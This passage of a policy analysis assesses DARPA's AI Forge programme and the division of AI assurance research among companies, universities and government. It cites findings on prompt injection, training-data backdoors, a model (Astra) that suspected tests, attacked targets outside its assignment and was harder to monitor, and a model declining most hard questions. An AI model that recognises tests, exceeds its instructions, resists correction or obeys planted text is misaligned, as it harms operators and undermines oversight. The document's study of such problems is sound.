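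Marge's letter to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, proposed projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million, excluding computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Each university could submit one proposal. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects the proposals, and a council led by DARPA and NSF chooses which teams present at a Pitch Day and which receive funding. The teams are expected to release their software under licences that let anyone use it.

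Universities were keen on AI Forge. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, and by late August the forum had 129 member institutions. The first round had closed by then, but no projects were active. DARPA expects to make only several awards a year, so most members will not receive one. Neither DARPA nor the forum appears to have announced any awards by late November. The delay is modest for a programme that opened in June, but it means AI Forge has no results to judge yet.

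By 25 November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second list of nine challenges, with assurance as a fourth area. One new challenge is to control AI systems that do research by themselves. None of the nine titles mentions poisoned training data or systems that keep learning, although broader titles, such as one on sustaining secure AI "through compromise and disruption", could cover both. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which helps it keep up with the technology, but a team on a one-year project will probably see two new lists before it finishes.

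### Whether companies neglect these problems

According to the guide, these challenges lack "immediate commercial payoff", so industry doesn't make them its main focus and they remain underfunded and under-explored. Marge's slides also state that "the market will not solve this organically."

DARPA's guide gives no figures for private spending or published research to support this. It reports that the workshop's participants agreed on the challenges, but the companies among them stood to gain from saying that the government should pay for the work. DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will let them draw on top university talent and build credibility in national security.

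The claim is wrong about problems that businesses share with the state. A bank whose agent reads email needs protection from hidden instructions as much as an intelligence agency does. OpenAI's GPT-Red, Anthropic's browser defences and Google's work on CaMeL all address this. Banks would also pay for agents that defer when unsure, stay within their permissions and leave a record that explains their failures. Anthropic even funds research into the inner workings of its models, which few customers ask for directly.

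Companies will probably improve reliability only as far as their customers will pay for it, which may fall well short of what a weapon or a power grid needs. Suppose a business gives agents a million tasks a year and each failure costs it $100. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% saves $900,000 a year, but cutting it again to 0.01% saves only $90,000. If each cut costs $500,000 a year, the business will buy the first and skip the second. A military command that gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, with each failure doing $10 million of damage, would save $9 million a year from the second cut.

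Governments also have good reason to fund research when companies would profit from a solution. On its programme page, DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning that rival companies could all use the results. Suppose a better method of detecting backdoors costs $100 million to develop and would save each of eight companies $30 million. Together they would gain $240 million, but none would pay for the method alone. This argument fits AI Forge better than the argument about neglect, because the programme asks teams to share their software.

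Public spending figures don't show whether the field is underfunded. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018, but that total covers AI of every kind. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes CLARA, one of DARPA's programmes on trustworthy systems, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone is hard to verify.

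AI Forge is small by comparison. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of an October press release, puts its funding at $40 million but does not give the number of years covered. The $40 million would pay for about 26 projects at $1.5 million each if none of it went to computing or administration.

The same department recently gave 20 university teams $150 million for basic research in many fields. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that each team will get about $7.5 million over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as the limit for a one-year AI Forge project. AI Forge's yearly funding is therefore reasonable, but it ends too soon. A year is long enough to build a set of tests, but one year's funding can't support a new doctoral student through a whole degree.

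### Needs that few businesses share

DARPA's claim is more convincing for four needs that are mainly the state's, though each has some commercial counterpart.

One problem is moving information safely between classification levels. In its January strategy, the Department of War said it wanted to give three million staff access to frontier models "at all classification levels". In its first list, AI Forge asks for sandboxes that stop an agent from leaking data between levels. Banks have a similar problem, because they must keep their merger advisers' files away from their traders, so some commercial designs may carry over. But few banks have to assume that a foreign intelligence service wrote one of the documents their agent is reading. Secrecy labels that can be raised but never lowered are also less of a problem for banks.

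Disconnected operation has even less commercial support. Phone makers spend money on making models small enough to run without a network, but they don't need a model to stay dependable for weeks aboard a warship while nobody ashore can correct it. None of the fifteen challenges mentions this problem. The first round also offered teams models only through the cloud, which is poorly suited to studying a system that has lost its connection.

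Aircraft and medical device makers already need evidence that can support certification, so the state isn't the only customer for better methods. But these companies usually certify products with a narrow purpose, which a frontier model lacks. DARPA wants measurements that officials can trace, repeat and defend.

The last need is secure learning in the field. Spam filters and card fraud detectors have long learned from data that criminals try to corrupt, but they are much simpler than frontier models. DARPA wants ways to tell real changes from planted data and to remove hostile data without retraining the whole system. It states in its guide that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, but gives no evidence. That may be true for a radar that faces a new kind of jamming every day, but it is less convincing for a model that recommends targets.

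The case for public research is therefore strongest for disconnected operation and for large models that learn in the field. AI Forge has covered both poorly so far, because one is missing from its first list and the other no longer appears in the titles on its second.

### Who works on what

The table gives examples of existing work on each problem, including results from Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

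| Problem | Companies | Universities and independent researchers | Government | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the operator's intent | A newer OpenAI model declined 52% of hard questions; an older one declined 1% | Payne found that GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with deadlines | DARPA is seeking models that defer when unsure | Accurate confidence on an operator's own tasks |
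| Limiting and stopping agents | Replit separated test databases from live ones | Sahoo proposed graduated limits but didn't test them | The Air Force uses an automatic backup on the F-16 | A reliable way to score the harm an action could do |
| Hidden instructions | OpenAI cut its own attacker's success rate to 0.05% | ETH Zurich helped design CaMeL | CAISI's new attacks raised a success rate from 11% to 81% | Protection against text that distorts what a model writes |
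| Poisoning and backdoors | Anthropic helped show that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor | The Alan Turing Institute took part in the same study | TrojAI's best detectors struggled with less reliable backdoors | Detection and removal in frontier models |
| Deceived cameras | Google supplied sample defences for GARD | Levine and Feizi's method certifies pictures against patches of limited size | SABER is attacking whole vehicles | Published failure rates from the field |
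| Explaining decisions | Anthropic traced one step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning | Inria traced a backdoor inside two fairly small models | DARPA is seeking explanations that predict behaviour | Methods that work on long tasks by agents |
| Tests that predict performance | OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks | Apollo found that Astra often suspected a test | AISI found that Astra's attack rate depended on its instructions | Tests that a model can't recognise |
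| Crossing classification levels | Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security users | Universities can study invented labels on public documents | DARPA is seeking secure sandboxes | Agents that neither leak secrets nor over-label their work |
| Working without a connection | Nvidia releases models that operators can run themselves | AI Forge's first round offered only cloud access | The Pentagon plans to put models on warships | Research on correcting and stopping isolated models |
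| Learning in the field | Developers normally keep weights fixed after release | Go programs retrained against one attack lost to new ones | DARPA put the problem on its first list | A way to tell real change from planted data |
| Evidence for certification | OpenAI published detailed test results for Astra | Feakins and colleagues described how safety cases work | The White House ordered standard test methods | Agreed failure rates for each use |

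The companies' column has the most results on frontier models, largely because companies have the models.

### What limits companies and universities

Companies mostly report on themselves, choosing the tests, the attacks and which results to publish, and a buyer can rarely repeat the work. OpenAI's own automated attacks on Astra suggested about a third of the risk that Gray Swan's attacks later revealed. Self-reported results can still be honest and useful. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though this did not help sales.

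Outside evaluators only partly solve the problem, because companies can limit their access and stop using them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One such evaluator, Apollo, had three days with Astra. There is also no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency that earlier tests of a flight-booking agent checked only the final booking. An agent can pass such a test despite making a huge mistake along the way.

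University researchers are freer to publish unfavourable findings about a company's model, but they usually can't inspect its internals. If AI Forge's cloud access turns out to be the ordinary commercial service, a team can send prompts and read answers but not examine the weights. That would be enough for studying attacks and long-running failures, but not for causal interpretability.

Universities also can't easily study classified conditions. The first round accepts only fundamental research, a category meant for publishable work. A team could test a classification sandbox by putting invented labels on news articles, which would reveal many design faults but not how the sandbox would handle real intelligence files, where one paragraph may be public and the next Top Secret. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval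 to take part. These rules are meant to protect security, but they shrink the pool of specialists.

Other programmes ease some of these limits. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NSF will start with ten computing hubs, or $10 million each if they share the money equally. The hubs will give more researchers computing power, but not the weights of closed models. HBCU Gameday's *North Carolina A&T receives huge grant from Dept. of War* (2026) describes a five-year, $10 million defence grant for trustworthy AI, autonomy and quantum computing. The university plans to use it partly to expand its capacity for sensitive or classified research. More of that capacity is needed, but $2 million a year is a small budget for three fields.

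### Too few people in government

Government has the classified networks and the authority to demand evidence, but lacks the staff to use them. GAO's survey of ten military AI projects, published on 14 October, covered systems for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, KJZZ reports.

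Those six tenets come from a 2021 memo and include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the memo isn't a formal instruction, though the department has signalled that staff should follow it. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow it. The survey therefore shows that a project can go ahead without meeting the tenets, but not that officials ignored them.

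Officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help. But GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the seven empty posts in its responsible-AI unit. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the understaffing and define its AI oversight office's responsibilities more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but hadn't acted by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

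CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a similar position. According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If one specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

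The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now also runs the centre. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

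Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders can't tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing.

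AISI's published tests of Astra showed buyers how often the model attacked targets outside its assignment and how far clearer instructions reduced these attacks. The difference in budgets probably overstates the gap between the two governments' testing, because other American agencies also test models. But they do much of this work in secret, so it does little to help a hospital or power company decide what to buy.

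NSF has made the first awards in a scholarship programme that trains students in AI and cybersecurity for government work. These students may eventually fill some of the empty posts, but they won't be ready to test the models that agencies are buying now.

### Proposals for public testing

One proposal is for the government to lead its own red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. A government red team could test a model on classified networks, with real documents and the operator's own tools. Companies and universities can't easily do this, so the team would cover conditions of actual use that self-reported results miss. DARPA's SABER programme is a start. It is building a red team from the contractors it selects, but the team has only two vehicles to attack and the exercises will end. A permanent team could test a model again whenever its supplier changed it.

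Red teams need people with the same rare skills as the developers' own teams. Red-team results have the same limits as other test results.

Another proposal relies on security frameworks from NIST, whose voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks. A more specific framework could state which attacks a tester must try, how many attempts to allow and what to record, so that different suppliers' results would be comparable, which they often aren't now. AI Forge's work on measurement could supply some of the methods. However, NIST would need staff to keep the framework current as attacks improve, and the framework would not by itself make a model more robust.

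The government has already begun a third approach under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. Models that score above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

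The order would help with access. Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra, and government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks. But the tests measure capability, so a model that can break into a power company's network could score the same whether it does so only on command or also when nobody asked. To assess controllability too, testers would have to use some of the 30 days to measure how often the model exceeds its instructions, resists correction or follows planted text.

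The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The objection is stronger because the NSA is also a customer and has used Claude Mythos for intelligence work. The order also sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a grid company can't tell whether it qualifies or, if the government turns it down, why.

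The group proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

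Published criteria would be cheap and useful, and would probably reveal no secrets. Outside assessors would add an independent check, and these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They depend on the government rather than developers for money, but the Pentagon, which sponsors several of them, has said that it considers delay more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Publishing at least a summary of each assessment would make pressure from a sponsor easier to notice.

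The same centres could help AI Forge, though it currently bars them from taking part. A university team could design a classification sandbox using public documents, and Lincoln Laboratory could then run it on real classified files and report how often it leaked. This would give the university evidence it can't gather itself, without its team needing access to the classified files.
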